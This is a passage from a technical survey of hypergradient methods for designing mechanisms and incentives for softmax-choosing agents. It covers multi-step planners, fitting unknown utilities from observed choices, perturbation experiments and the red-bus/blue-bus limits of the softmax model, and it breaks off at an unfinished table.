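The learned auctions earn 3% to 4% less than the benchmarks, but bidders can easily understand their payment rule. Training converged faster and to higher revenue than with the exact *hypergradient*, the designer's gradient including the agents' re-optimisation. Training time also grew much more slowly with the number of bidders than it did with the exact hypergradient.

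*Incentive Design for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also avoids the inverse matrix, in settings where agents may have several equally good responses. It rewrites the agents' optimality as a constraint on the designer's problem and proves that the resulting first-order method converges for agents who plan over time.

| Method | Agents' behaviour | Which equilibrium | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | softmax | unique, by restricting the mechanism | linear system over all listed actions |
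| Chen and colleagues | softmax | best or worst found | the same, plus restarts |
| Thoma and colleagues | near-exact, with a coordinator | highest entropy | advance training; grows with the number of joint actions |
| Ho and colleagues | exact, continuous bids | unique, or the branch being followed | two equilibrium computations per update |

Thoma and colleagues' block still lists every joint action, and its computation grows in proportion to their number, so ten players with 16 actions each would need about a trillion entries. Ho and colleagues' method avoids the list but follows whichever branch it starts on. With the two device buyers at β = 5, the starting point would determine whether the designer expects to earn 0.43 or 0.07 per buyer at a price of 0.50.

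## What changes when agents plan over many steps?

The buyers in the earlier sections choose once. Other agents make a series of choices, each affecting what they can do next. A shopper who expects a sale may wait for it, so tomorrow's price changes what the shopper does today, even if today's offers stay the same. The covariance identity still holds at every step once long-run values replace one-time utilities. The covariance is harder to estimate, though, because a designer can't easily send an agent back to the same moment and have it choose again.

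### Softmax choice with a future

The usual model is a *Markov decision process*. At each step the agent is in a state s and picks an action a. It receives a reward r(s, a; θ) and moves to a new state s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a; θ). A reward t steps ahead is weighted by γ^t relative to one received now, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1.

Suppose the agent also gets a bonus of 1/β times the entropy of its choice at every step, as in the one-step problem. Its best policy is then a softmax in each state:

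P(a | s) = exp(β·Q(s, a)) / Z(s), where Z(s) = Σ exp(β·Q(s, b)),

Q(s, a) = r(s, a; θ) + γ·E[V(s′)],

V(s) = (1/β)·log Z(s).

Q(s, a) is the agent's long-run value of picking action a in state s and choosing well afterwards. V(s), the value of being in state s, is the smoothed maximum W from the one-step problem.

Q and V each depend on the other, so the agent has to solve for them together. In one method, soft value iteration, the agent guesses V, computes Q from it, recomputes V from Q, and repeats. Yang, Gao and Yuan (2025), in *Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via the Development of Hyper-gradient without Lower-Level Convexity*, use the fact that each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so there is exactly one solution. A planner's choices depend on its own later choices, much as the two device buyers' choices depended on each other, but discounting rules out multiple equilibria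 however sharp the softmax is.

Suppose a seller charges 0.60 today and 0.50 tomorrow. The buyer values the item at 0.8, β is 10, and both sides discount tomorrow by 0.9. If the buyer waits, tomorrow's choice is the one worked through earlier, where the probability of buying is 0.953 and V is 0.305. Waiting is worth 0.9 × 0.305 = 0.274 today, while buying is worth 0.2, so the buyer buys today with probability 0.322. The seller expects to earn 0.484.

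### The gradient over a whole trajectory

Let r0 be the designer's reward and γ0 its discount factor. Write Q0(s, a) for the designer's long-run value if the agent picks a in state s, and V0(s) for its average over the agent's choices. V0(s) has the same form as the designer's objective in the one-step problem, so

∇V0(s) = E[∇Q0(s, a)] + β·Cov(Q0(s, a), ∇Q(s, a)).

Since Q0(s, a) = r0(s, a; θ) + γ0·E[V0(s′)], its gradient contains ∇V0(s′), which we can expand in the same way, and so on for every later step. The result is the hypergradient:

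∇F = E Σ γ0^t·{∇r0(s_t, a_t) + V0(s_t)·∇log p(s_t | s_{t−1}, a_{t−1}) + β·Cov(Q0(s_t, a), ∇Q(s_t, a))},

where the sum runs over steps t, and p at t = 0 is the distribution of starting states. The ∇r0 and ∇log p parts are the direct term. With the agent's policy held fixed, θ can change what the designer earns in each state and also which states the agent reaches. The response term is now a sum of covariances, one for each step, each taken over the actions available in the current state.

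The covariance needs ∇Q, which comes from the same recursion. By the envelope theorem, ∇V(s) = E[∇Q(s, a)], so

∇Q(s, a) = ∇r(s, a) + γ·E[∇V(s′) + V(s′)·∇log p(s′ | s, a)].

If θ affects only rewards, ∇Q(s, a) is the expected discounted sum of ∇r along the agent's path after it picks a. Yang and colleagues also write ∇V with a matrix inverse, (I − γP)⁻¹, where P holds the probabilities of moving between states. Computing ∇V this way means solving a linear system like the one for interacting agents. The designer can avoid this by following the agent's path, because the inverse equals I + γP + γ²P² + … and each step samples the next term.

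For the seller, the gradient with respect to tomorrow's price involves these values:

| Today's choice | Buy | Wait | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.322 | 0.678 | |
| Buyer's long-run value Q | 0.200 | 0.274 | 0.250 |
| Seller's long-run value Q0 | 0.600 | 0.429 | 0.484 |
| Slope of Q in tomorrow's price | 0 | −0.857 | −0.581 |

The direct term is 0.581, from the buyers who wait and then pay the higher price. Tomorrow's response contributes −0.138, because a few of them decide not to buy. Today's response contributes +0.321, because a higher price tomorrow makes waiting less attractive and the seller earns more from a buyer who buys today than from one who waits. The total is 0.764, and a finite difference gives the same figure.

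Suppose the seller keeps today's price at 0.60 and uses this gradient to set tomorrow's. Tomorrow's price settles at about 0.71, and the seller earns 0.557. If the gradient leaves out today's response, tomorrow's price is 0.63 and the seller earns 0.550. If it leaves out both responses, tomorrow's price rises until nobody buys then, and the seller earns 0.528.

### Two forms of the same covariance

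As in the one-step case, the designer can centre either factor of the covariance:

β·E[Q0·(∇Q − ∇V)] = β·E[(Q0 − V0)·∇Q].

For the choice between buying today and waiting, both sides equal 0.321. The left-hand form comes from *Contextual Bilevel Reinforcement Learning for Incentive Alignment* (Thoma, Pasztor and colleagues, 2024), whose algorithm is HPGD (Hyper Policy Gradient Descent). Kudo and colleagues use the right-hand form in BC-HG (Boltzmann Covariance HyperGradient) and call Q0 − V0 the *Benefit*. The Benefit is positive when the agent's action is better for the designer than the agent's average action in that state.

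The forms are equal on average but need different samples. HPGD estimates ∇Q(s, a) by following the agent after it picks a in state s, and ∇V(s) by following it again from s with a fresh choice. This is the multi-step version of drawing two choices per buyer. To keep runs finite, HPGD stops each one with probability 1 − γ at every step. A run is still going at step t with probability γ^t, so the undiscounted sum of ∇r over a run equals the discounted sum on average. With γ = 0.99, a run lasts about 100 steps on average.

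A designer can easily start runs from any chosen state in a simulator, but not when it can only watch a working robot or a real shopper. It then has to find repeat visits to a state s in the data it already has. It can estimate ∇V(s) by averaging over all visits to s, and ∇Q(s, a) by averaging over the visits in which the agent chose a. But if the agent chose the same action on every visit, the two averages use the same runs, so their difference is zero and the response term disappears from the estimate. One-step estimators failed in the same way when no pair of sampled choices differed.

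BC-HG needs only the run that followed the action the agent took. If a buyer waits and buys tomorrow, the sampled ∇Q is −0.9, one discounted payment. The Benefit of waiting is 0.429 − 0.484 = −0.055, so this buyer contributes 10 × (−0.055) × (−0.9) = 0.50 to the estimate. A buyer who buys today or never buys contributes nothing. The average over all buyers is 0.321.

The Benefit still depends on what the designer would have earned from actions the agent didn't take. BC-HG estimates this with a *critic*, a learned approximation of Q0, and averages the critic's values using the agent's known action probabilities. When there are few states, the critic is a table that BC-HG fills in as the agent acts and keeps between updates. The table holds a random starting value for any action the agent has never tried, so BC-HG still benefits from an agent that varies its actions, though that variety can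 come from earlier batches. The critic stores only one number per action, while HPGD needs a vector, ∇V, with one entry for each design parameter.

| Method | Symbol for the entropy weight, 1/β | What the designer can change | Centred factor | Runs from chosen states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPGD | λ | rewards, transitions, starting states | ∇Q | yes |
| SoBiRL (Yang and colleagues) | τ | rewards | ∇Q | yes, when sampling |
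| BC-HG | β | rewards, transitions, starting states | Q0 | no |

An entropy weight of 0.001 is a sharpness of 1,000. The symbols are especially confusing for HPGD and BC-HG. In one of their experiments, Thoma and colleagues use λ for the entropy weight and β for the cost of penalties, and Kudo and colleagues swap the two letters in their version of it.

### Agents that are not fully trained

All three methods need the agent's response to the current θ, so the agent has to learn again, at least partly, after every update. An agent that is still learning won't follow the softmax policy exactly. Thoma and colleagues assume that its action probabilities are within δ of the optimal ones in root mean square. They prove that after T updates with step size α, the expected squared size of the gradient is of order

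1/(αT) + δ + α.

If α and δ both shrink like 1/√T, so does the whole expression. The designer can therefore treat the agent's learning method as a black box, provided that it gets close enough to the optimum. Soft value iteration and natural policy gradient provably reach accuracy δ in about log(1/δ) steps, and soft Q-learning, which learns from sampled experience, provably does so in about log(1/δ)/δ² steps.

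The theorem guarantees convergence only to a point where the gradient is zero, which may be a poor local optimum. It is also of little practical use for deciding how accurate the agent must be. The proof assumes that δ is at most half the smallest probability that the optimal policy gives to any action. At a sharpness of 1,000, with γ = 0.99 and rewards up to 1, the proof's worst-case lower bound on that probability is about e^−200,000.

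A designer who controls the agent's training can avoid most of the training steps. Thoma and colleagues usually train the agent briefly and occasionally train it for much longer. They then divide the change in the gradient between two training lengths by the probability of running the longer one. On average, the resulting estimate is the same as if every run had been long, but its variance grows in proportion to K, where a larger K means a more accurate agent. The expected number of steps falls from order K·2^K to order K². At K = 10, ignoring constants, that is a drop from roughly 10,000 steps to 100.

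Yang and colleagues reduce the number of updates instead. The sampled version of their method, SoBiRL, uses momentum, and its average squared gradient falls roughly like T^(−2/3) after T updates, faster than HPGD's T^(−1/2). But each update uses a batch that grows like T^(4/3), so reaching a squared gradient of ε takes on the order of ε^−3.5 samples, ignoring logarithms. HPGD needs about ε^−2 because it uses only a couple of runs per update.

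Kudo and colleagues argue that HPGD's guarantee carries over to BC-HG because the two gradients are mathematically equal. This holds for the exact formulas, but the algorithm uses a learned critic, whose errors bias the Benefit in a way the theorem doesn't cover.

### Steering an agent through four rooms

Both groups tested their methods on Four-Rooms, a grid of 104 cells in which an agent walks to a goal worth 1. A third of its moves go in a random direction. The designer earns 1 whenever the agent passes through a marked cell. To steer the agent there, the designer can spread penalties of up to 0.2 in total across the cells, but it loses reward for them when the agent reaches the goal.

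In the original version, Thoma and colleagues drew the goal at random from two cells and used 10,000 steps of experience per gradient. They compared HPGD with Adaptive Model Design, which computes the exact gradient from complete knowledge of the environment. Across nine combinations of entropy weight and penalty cost, Adaptive Model Design did better in five and tied in two. HPGD did better in the other two, scoring 0.91 to 0.58 and 0.73 to 0.39. Thoma and colleagues attribute this to noise in the sampled gradient, which let HPGD escape a local optimum with too few penalties.

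Kudo and colleagues removed one of the goals because an agent with two destinations takes different actions in the same cell, which hides HPGD's weakness. They also cut the batch size to 100, fewer than the number of cells, and set the cost of penalties to 5, the highest of the three values that Thoma and colleagues had tried. They tested entropy weights of 0.005, 0.003 and 0.001 with ten random seeds each, and BC-HG did best at all three. The versions of HPGD that couldn't start runs from chosen cells did worse as the entropy weight fell, and at 0.001 they got stuck with no penalties.

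The sharpness of the agent's softmax policy explains this pattern. Delaying the goal's reward by one step lowers the agent's return by about 0.01. At an entropy weight of 0.005, an action worth 0.01 less than the best one is about 7 times less likely, but at 0.001 it is about 22,000 times less likely. At the lower weight, hardly any batch of 100 contains two different actions in the same cell, so the estimated response term is usually zero. That leaves the direct term, which contains only the loss from the penalties, so gradient ascent removes them.

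This version of the task is unfavourable to HPGD by design, although a robot with one destination is not unusual. The comparison isolates the change well because one version of HPGD used the same critic as BC-HG and differed only in how it computed the response term. BC-HG still beat that version.

The comparison with SoBiRL is less informative because Kudo and colleagues implemented it with a shortcut that replaces ∇Q with ∇r, the gradient of the immediate reward. In Four-Rooms the penalty depends on the cell and not on the action, so ∇r is the same for every action and the shortcut's response term is zero. SoBiRL therefore got stuck in the same place as a method that ignores the agent's response. The formula Yang and colleagues prove keeps the whole discounted sum of reward gradients.

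Yang and colleagues tested their method, SoBiRL, on learning a reward function from preferences between pairs of recorded runs, in three Atari games and three simulated robots. Here the designer is a reward model and the agent is a program trained on its rewards. SoBiRL scored higher than HPGD on five of the six tasks, but in four of those the gap was smaller than the larger of the two standard deviations over five seeds. In the game BeamRider, SoBiRL's reward model agreed with the true preferences only about 54% of the time, against 85% for an older method that ignores the response term, yet its agent scored 8,460 against 6,125. Yang and colleagues think the response term makes the method explore for rewards that produce a better policy. But the designer's stated objective was to predict preferences, and 54% is close to guessing, so the higher game scores don't show that the gradient optimised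 that objective.

### A building and a game

Kudo and colleagues also designed a building with four zones. The agent, a standard controller with a sharpness of 10, runs two heating and cooling units. The designer sets eight numbers: an insulation level for each zone and an airflow level for each of four connections between zones. The goals are even temperatures, low energy use and cheap construction. The controller's long-run value is quadratic in its action, so its softmax policy is a bell curve around the best action, as it was for the buyer facing a quadratic price in the section on sampling.

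The state is now a list of continuous temperatures, and the agent never visits the same state twice, so HPGD trains a neural network to predict ∇V. The network has eight outputs, one for each design parameter, while BC-HG's critic has one. BC-HG reached the best score, about −200, in the fewest updates. HPGD improved more slowly or got worse, and at the largest learning rate it mostly cut construction costs without achieving even temperatures or low energy use. Ignoring the response term gave slow but steady progress because the designer and the controller have similar objectives.

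Random search could probably have found a design that scored about −200, at least with only eight parameters, since scores among 10,000 randomly drawn buildings typically ranged from about −600 to −150. The plotted averages leave out the best and worst of the ten runs at each update.

Ignoring the response did much more harm in a small game where the designer's and agent's interests conflict. From a starting state S, the agent can go to A or to B, and earns 1 either way. The designer earns 1 when the agent goes to A, and nothing when it goes straight to B. At A, with probability p, the designer lets the agent earn another 2 and return through B. Otherwise it makes the agent lose 1 and sends it straight back to S. The designer prefers the quick return, because the agent can then visit A again sooner.

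If we ignore discounting and entropy, going to A earns the agent 3p/(2 + p) per step on average, and going to B earns it 1/2, so the agent is indifferent at p = 0.4. A designer that ignores how the agent responds lowers p to about 0.4, and the agent then goes to A only 47% of the time. BC-HG gives up some quick returns by keeping p at about 0.53, and the agent nearly always goes to A. The seller who raised the price of the messaging device until the market collapsed also ignored how others would respond, and the same remedy applies there.

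Kudo and colleagues varied the number of updates per round from 1 to 20. BC-HG did well at nearly every setting, while the alternatives were sensitive to the number of updates. BC-HG also did better in a final test, in which the designer pushes a controlled system towards a target, but the results varied widely over 20 seeds.

### What BC-HG has to know

BC-HG assumes that the agent is optimal and that the designer can read its policy and value functions. Kudo and colleagues consider this reasonable when the agent is a known program, such as the building's controller, which finds its best response by solving an equation. The designer can read the solution without changing the program. Kudo and colleagues add that a designer can often estimate an agent's policy and values from its behaviour. They don't address agents that are suboptimal or can't be inspected, which they leave to future work.

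How much the designer needs to know depends on what θ controls. The agent's value function V appears in ∇Q only multiplied by ∇log p, which is zero when θ changes rewards but not transitions. A seller who sets prices over several days therefore needs the sharpness, the buyer's choice probabilities and a record of payments, because ∇r is −1 when the buyer pays and 0 otherwise. The buyer's value for the item affects the gradient only through the choice probabilities.

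## How is the gradient computed when agents' utilities are unknown?

A shop can't observe its customers' utilities, but it has a record of the prices it charged and who bought. To get a gradient, the designer can fit a choice model to this record and differentiate the model, or change θ a little and measure what happens.

### Fitting a choice model

Let ω stand for whatever the designer doesn't know about the agent's utility, such as the buyer's value v. Maximum likelihood picks the ω that makes the recorded choices most probable. For one recorded choice a, the gradient of its log-probability is

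∇_ω log P(a) = β·(∇_ω u(a) − E[∇_ω u]).

This is the score again, taken with respect to ω instead of θ, and Z drops out as before. It depends on how the observed choice differs from the choice expected under the model.

Suppose 1,000 visitors saw a price of 0.50 and 953 of them bought. A seller who guesses v = 0.7 and β = 10 expects 881 purchases. The slope of the log-likelihood in v is 10 × (953 − 881) = 720, so the seller should raise the guess for v. The slope reaches zero at v = 0.8, where the model predicts 953 purchases. The seller can then use the fitted utility in the covariance identity as if it were the buyer's known utility.

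### What choices reveal

Fitting the record doesn't determine β and v separately. At a price of 0.50, the log odds of buying are β(v − 0.5), and the seller can learn from the record only that this equals 3. Buyers with β = 10 and v = 0.8, β = 5 and v = 1.1, or β = 50 and v = 0.56 all fit perfectly. The slopes of the seller's revenue for these buyers are 0.73, 0.84 and −0.18 respectively, so the seller can't tell whether to raise the price.

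Sales at a second price determine both β and v. If 881 of 1,000 visitors buy at 0.60, the log odds of buying at that price are 2. They fall by 1 when the price rises by 0.10 to 0.70, so β = 10 and v = 0.8.

An and Du (2026), in *DIML*, prove the general statement for an agent who responds by softmax to what other agents do. Taking logs of the ratio of two choice probabilities gives

β·u(a) − β·u(b) = log P(a) − log P(b),

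so choices identify every difference in βu, and nothing else. An unknown constant remains, and if β is also unknown, so does the scale of u. Neither matters for the one-step response term, as the derivation showed. The scale does matter if the designer wants to know the buyer's welfare in dollars.

The response term depends on the slope of βu in θ, but data collected under a single mechanism contain only the level of βu. The data must therefore include changes in θ that are unrelated to demand. Suppose β is 10 and the seller charges 0.50 on quiet days, when buyers value the item at 0.6, and 0.60 on busy days, when they value it at 0.8. The log odds of buying are then 1 on quiet days and 2 on busy days. A seller who ignores the difference between the days would estimate β at −10 and conclude that higher prices attract buyers. Randomising the price avoids this error.

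### Why noisy choosers are easier to learn from

For a single posted price, an exact maximiser is easier to learn about than a noisy chooser. Bisecting on the price finds the buyer's value v to within 0.001 in ten tries. When there are many options, noisy choosers are easier to learn about, because an exact maximiser's choices show only which option is best.

*Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2022) studies a leader with m actions and a follower with n. The leader commits to a strategy, possibly a random mixture of its actions, and the follower responds by softmax. The follower's utility is an m × n table. If the leader can see the follower's full choice probabilities, each leader strategy yields n − 1 utility differences, and m independent strategies yield all m(n − 1) of them, however large n is.

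If the leader sees only single choices, the number of observations it needs is of order

m·log(mn/δ)/(ρε²),

where ε is the accuracy, δ is the allowed chance of failure, and ρ is the smallest probability the follower gives to any action during learning. For typical noisy followers ρ is of order 1/n. Earlier methods for exact maximisers can need exponentially many observations in the worst case.

The formula also shows when the advantage disappears. An action worth 0.5 less than the best one is about 55 times less likely at β = 8. At β = 100 the ratio is about 10²², so the worse action will practically never be observed. In simulations with β from 0.5 to 16, Wu and colleagues found slower learning when the follower was very noisy (low β) and more erratic learning when it was sharp (high β). For sharp followers they added a step that changes the leader's strategy whenever the responses concentrate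 on one action. The step helped, but less as β rose. All of their games were synthetic because they couldn't get access to the sensitive data on human play in security games.

Their opening example shows why a designer should care about options that a rational agent would never pick. A follower gets 0.9 from one action and 1 from the other, whatever the leader does. If the follower takes the worse action, the leader earns 100 under its first strategy and loses 99 under its second. If the follower takes the better action, the leader earns 0.9 under the first strategy and 1.1 under the second, so the second is best against an exact maximiser. But a softmax follower with β = 8 takes the worse action 31% of the time, so on average the first strategy earns about 32 and the second loses about 30.

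### Agents who are still learning

Fitting softmax choices to utilities assumes that agents already know the utility of each option, but new participants in a market usually don't. An and Du model each agent as keeping a running score for every action. After each round, the agent moves each action's score part of the way towards the utility that action would have given against the others' actual choices. It then chooses its next action by softmax over the scores, with some random exploration.

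DIML runs this model with a candidate payoff rule, often a neural network. It evaluates the rule on the actions each agent could have taken, updates the scores, and predicts the next choice. It then adjusts the rule to make the recorded choices more likely, without ever observing a payoff. With four agents and five actions each, a round takes 20 evaluations of the rule, while a full payoff table would have 2,500 entries.

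In that setting, with a randomly generated network as the true rule, DIML recovered payoff differences more accurately than fitting the full table did. On congestion tolls and subsidies for public goods, a model that already had the right formula did better than DIML, with almost no error. With 40 to 300 agents, DIML still recovered payoff differences closely, but its predictions of the whole group's behavior got worse as the group grew. When An and Du gave DIML a wrong value for a learning parameter such as β, its predictions were poor in every setting where they tried this.

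All the agents were simulated, and the consistency proof covers independent softmax responses to fixed payoffs, not learning histories. A designer who uses this method relies on the assumed learning rule at least as much as on the data.

### Why planning agents are harder

If an agent plans ahead, even perfect knowledge of its choices may not be enough to determine the hypergradient. Suppose the seller who charges 0.60 today and 0.50 tomorrow can also set k, the probability that the item is still in stock tomorrow, and that k is currently 0.8. Tomorrow's choice is worth 0.305 to the buyer if the item is in stock and nothing otherwise, so waiting is worth 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.305 = 0.220. Buying now is worth 0.2, and the buyer buys today with probability 0.451.

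A second buyer gets an extra 0.2 in utility from tomorrow's visit if the item is in stock, whether or not they buy it, but loses 0.144 by leaving empty-handed today. Since 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.144, the two effects cancel, and the two buyers behave identically on both days. But the slope of the seller's income in k is +0.061 for the first buyer and −0.054 for the second, because a better chance of stock tomorrow makes waiting more attractive to both buyers, but much more so to the second.

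This is an instance of *potential-based shaping*, which Ng, Harada and Russell described in 1999. Choose any function Φ of the state and replace the agent's reward with

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ·E[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s).

The long-run value of every action in state s then falls by the same amount, Φ(s), so the softmax probabilities don't change. In the example, Φ is −0.2 when the item is in stock tomorrow and zero otherwise. The agent's value function V becomes V − Φ, so the hypergradient has an arbitrary error whenever θ affects which states the agent reaches. If θ changes only payments, the hypergradient doesn't depend on V, so the ambiguity doesn't affect it.

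### Pooling the designer's own changes

The two buyers' choices start to differ as soon as the seller changes k. At k = 0.9 the first buys today 38% of the time and the second 34%. In general, let w be the buyer's unknown payoff from waiting and g the unknown payoff from the visit. Choices made at k = 0.8 determine w + 0.72g, and choices made at k = 0.9 determine w + 0.81g, so the seller can solve for w and g.

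*Reward-Estimated Hypergradient for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Black-Box Follower* (Kusaka, Kudo et al., 2026) turns this into an algorithm, RE-HG. A designer running gradient ascent already changes the environment at every update, so it collects the varied data without extra experiments. At each update, RE-HG records the agent's behaviour and fits a reward to it by maximum likelihood. It then combines that fit with all the earlier ones, recomputes the agent's policy and values from the combined reward, and uses them in the BC-HG formula to compute the hypergradient.

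The theorem behind the combining step assumes that the reward is linear, r(s, a) = ω·φ(s, a), with features φ that the designer knows. Let ψ(s, a) be the expected discounted total of the features after the agent picks a in state s. The likelihood gradient is again observed minus expected, with ψ in the place of ∇_ω u. Let Σ_k be the covariance matrix of ψ across the agent's choices, averaged over the states it visits under design k. If Σ_k is zero in some direction, moving ω in that direction leaves the agent's behaviour under design k unchanged. Each fitted ω_k is therefore right except for an unknown error in those directions. RE-HG solves

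(Σ_1 + … + Σ_K)·ω = Σ_1·ω_1 + … + Σ_K·ω_K.

Multiplying by Σ_k removes the unknown error in ω_k. The solution can be wrong only in directions that no design reveals. If the only such direction adds a constant to every reward, ω equals the true reward up to that constant, which doesn't affect the hypergradient. Any other error in ω changes the hypergradient by at most a proportional amount.

With finite data, directions whose values should be zero get small positive values instead, and dividing by these would greatly inflate the estimate. RE-HG discards every direction whose value is below a threshold and gives the remaining ones equal weight. The convergence proof for finite samples assumes the designs are fixed in advance. Another version of the proof allows designs chosen along the way, but it applies to a modified algorithm that computes Σ_k from earlier or separate data, not to the algorithm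 that Kusaka and colleagues ran.

RE-HG also assumes that the agent plays its best softmax response, and it needs either the transition probabilities or a simulator. It doesn't need the sharpness separately, because the fit returns the reward already multiplied by it. (The paper's own β is the entropy weight, the inverse of sharpness.)

The hardest test used a building with eight zones and four heating and cooling units, a larger version of the one on which Kudo and colleagues tested BC-HG. The controller's objective gives the most weight to one office that has no unit of its own, so the controller has to heat or cool that office through its neighbours.

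| Method | Size of the gradient before clipping | Designer's return |
|---|---|---|
| RE-HG | about 10 | −130 |
| Reward fitted once, at the start | about 10 million | clearly worse than RE-HG |
| Oracle with the true reward, best learning rate | about 1,000 | −171 |
| Oracle, response term scaled down | not reported | −154 |
| Response term left out | not reported | −153 |

The drop from 10 million to 10 can't be attributed to pooling alone, because the version that fitted the reward once also kept the weak directions.

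Kusaka and colleagues stress that RE-HG beat an oracle with the exact gradient because of the optimisation, not because its own gradient was more accurate. The controller put so much weight on one office that the true response term swamped the costs in the direct term, and gradient ascent got stuck. The oracle did worse than a method that ignored the response altogether. RE-HG recovered a flatter reward, which kept the two terms in proportion. When Kusaka and colleagues cut the weight on that office from 30 to 20 or 10, the oracle improved a lot. The result supports limiting the response term when it becomes very large. A designer who knows the true reward could do that too, though simply rescaling the term closed less than half of the gap.

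In a two-state problem built to expose shaping, the pooled version found the right design, as the theorem implies it should, and a single fit did not. In a small conflict-of-interest game like the one in the last section, RE-HG performed about as well as the oracle, although its estimated reward matched the true one poorly. The errors were in situations the agent rarely reached, so they barely affected the gradient's direction. Wrong features did little harm in the building, where the return stayed near −130 even after Kusaka and colleagues left out interactions that were part of the true reward.

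### Imitating people directly

A designer can also model behaviour without modelling utility. Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) did this in *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, using an investment game for four people. In each round, every player received coins and chose how many to put into a common fund. The fund grew by 60%, and a mechanism divided it among the players. One player often started with more coins than the other three.

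The DeepMind researchers first recorded people playing. They trained neural networks to imitate the players' contributions and votes, then trained a mechanism by policy gradient to win as many of the simulated votes as possible. They then tested it on new people, added the new data and repeated the process. Repeating matters because the imitators are reliable only for mechanisms like those the recorded players had faced.

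People who had played under both mechanisms being compared preferred the learned mechanism to an equal split (66% of votes), to paying players in proportion to what they contributed (61%), and to paying them in proportion to the share of their own coins they contributed (55%). A mechanism trained the same way, but on simulated players who maximised their own earnings, received 43% of the vote against the learned mechanism. It paid mostly the three poorer players, and wealthy human players soon stopped contributing, which left less for everyone. When all four players started with equal wealth, the two mechanisms did equally well. The human data therefore helped where people departed from the rational model, but collecting it required recording roughly 4,000 participants before the main experiments.

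### Changing the mechanism and watching

The second approach needs no model of the agent. *Reserve Price Optimization for First Price Auctions* (Feng, Lahaie and colleagues, 2020) uses it to set the minimum bid in online advertising auctions where winners pay their own bids. The method raises the minimum by, say, 10% in one random slice of auctions, lowers it by 10% in another, and divides the difference in average revenue by the difference between the two minimums. The result includes the bidders' response and is an unbiased estimate of revenue's average slope between the two minimums, however the bidders behave. The estimate is noisy, and halving the gap between the minimums quadruples its variance.

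For the buyer who values the item at 0.8, at β = 10, here is how the two routes estimate the slope at a price of 0.50 from 1,000 visitors at each of two prices:

| Prices tried | Revenue difference: average | Standard deviation | Fitted softmax: average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.49 and 0.51 | 0.726 | 0.24 | 0.73 | 0.24 |
| 0.45 and 0.55 | 0.715 | 0.05 | 0.73 | 0.05 |
| 0.50 and 0.60 | 0.522 | 0.07 | 0.73 | 0.02 |

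The true slope is 0.727. Using the model with the same two nearby prices does not make the estimate more precise. The model helps when the prices are further from the one in question, because the formula links them, so a seller can use years of old records. This works only if buyers follow the formula.

Randomising prices across individuals doesn't capture how their choices affect each other. If a large crowd were buying the messaging device at β = 2 and a price of 0.50, a discount for a few random people would change their chance of buying by only half as much as the same discount for everyone. To estimate the full response, the seller also has to measure how buyers react to the share of the crowd that buys.

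In *Policy Learning with Competing Agents*, Sahoo and Wager (2022) design experiments to estimate the gradient when agents compete. In their running example, a college has a fixed number of places. Applicants work on their grades and test scores in response to the admission rule and last year's cutoff, and their combined efforts move the next cutoff. The college adds small random changes, averaging zero, to the rule and cutoff that each applicant faces. Regressing outcomes on these changes estimates each part of the gradient, including the effect through the cutoff, without disturbing the equilibrium. Sahoo and Wager prove that the estimate converges to the true gradient as the number of applicants grows, and they test it in simulations and on partly simulated data from a US education survey begun in 1988.

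Both experiments adjust only a few numbers. When there are many parameters, the designer can change all of them at once in random directions and estimate the gradient from two trials, however many parameters there are. *Data-Driven Mechanism Design via Multi-Agent Revealed Preferences* (Snow and Krishnamurthy, 2026) updates a mechanism this way, using only observations of how agents play. The goal is social optimality rather than the designer's own utility. A linear program measures how far the observed play is from being optimal for the group under some set of well-behaved utilities, and the updates reduce that distance. The updates provably converge to the mechanism with the smallest distance.

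Nudging all the parameters at once adds more noise, because each parameter's estimate picks up the effects of all the others. With 1,000 separate prices whose slopes are all 0.7, a single pair of trials estimates each slope with a standard deviation of about 22, even with unlimited customers in each trial. A fitted model avoids this noise because one pair of simulated choices gives a comparison for every parameter. A pricing network with thousands of weights is therefore poorly suited to learning from live experiments alone.

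| Route | What the designer records | What has to vary | What the designer has to assume or know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted softmax, one-step choices | choices, and the mechanism behind each | θ | softmax choice, form of the utility |
| DIML | sequences of everyone's actions | the other agents' actions | the agents' learning rule |
| RE-HG | the agent's paths through the states | how θ moves the agent between states | optimal agent, linear reward, known features, a simulator |
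| Democratic AI | people's choices and votes | the mechanisms people play under | imitators that generalise to new mechanisms |
| Perturbation | the designer's own results | θ, at random and by small steps | that agents respond within the experiment |

Feng and colleagues count only immediate responses to the minimum bid, which bidders see before they bid. They note that a bidder who wins too few auctions may raise its bids over hours or weeks, which a short experiment doesn't detect.

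Feng and colleagues also combined the two routes. Revenue is the minimum bid times the share of auctions in which someone is willing to pay it, plus the amount by which winning bids exceed it. They fitted a curve to the first part using data from every round so far, and estimated the second part from the current experiment, leaving out high bids that a change in the minimum would hardly affect. This reached good prices faster than the plain difference. A logistic curve, which is the softmax rule for one buyer, fitted well when buyers' values were uniformly distributed, but real bid data needed a small neural network. One version discarded high bids, assuming that bidders raise their bids only as far as the new minimum. When the simulated bidders instead played the auction's equilibrium, that version could settle on a clearly worse price, while the plain difference did not.

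## How wrong is the gradient if agents do not choose by softmax?

A softmax model predicts where buyers go when a price rise drives them away, even if the sales records contain no evidence of where they go. The prediction comes from Luce's assumption that the odds between two options don't depend on what else is available, a property called *independence of irrelevant alternatives* (IIA). If one option gets worse, the odds between the others stay the same, so their shares all grow in the same proportion. An option with a 40% share picks up four times as many of the lost buyers as one with a 10% share, even if the smaller one is nearly identical to the item whose price rose.

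Transport economists call this the red bus/blue bus problem. Suppose commuters split evenly between driving and a blue bus, and the bus company paints half its buses red. Softmax predicts that the share who drive falls from a half to a third, although the new color gives drivers no reason to switch to the bus.

### Two nearly identical items

Suppose a seller offers two nearly identical items at a price of 1 each. A third of visitors buy the first, a third buy the second and a third buy nothing. When the seller raises the price of the first by a cent, its share falls by 2.2 percentage points. A softmax with β = 10 and a value of 1 for each item reproduces these shares and the drop, and implies that half of the buyers the first item loses switch to the second and half buy nothing.

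Now suppose that two thirds of visitors want the item so much that they would pay far more than 1, and pick between the twins almost at random, while the other third would never buy. If the keen buyers choose by softmax with β = 13.3, the seller sees exactly the same numbers. But every buyer the first item loses now takes the twin. For 1,000 visitors and a one-cent rise:

| | Softmax, β = 10 | Keen buyers and refusers |
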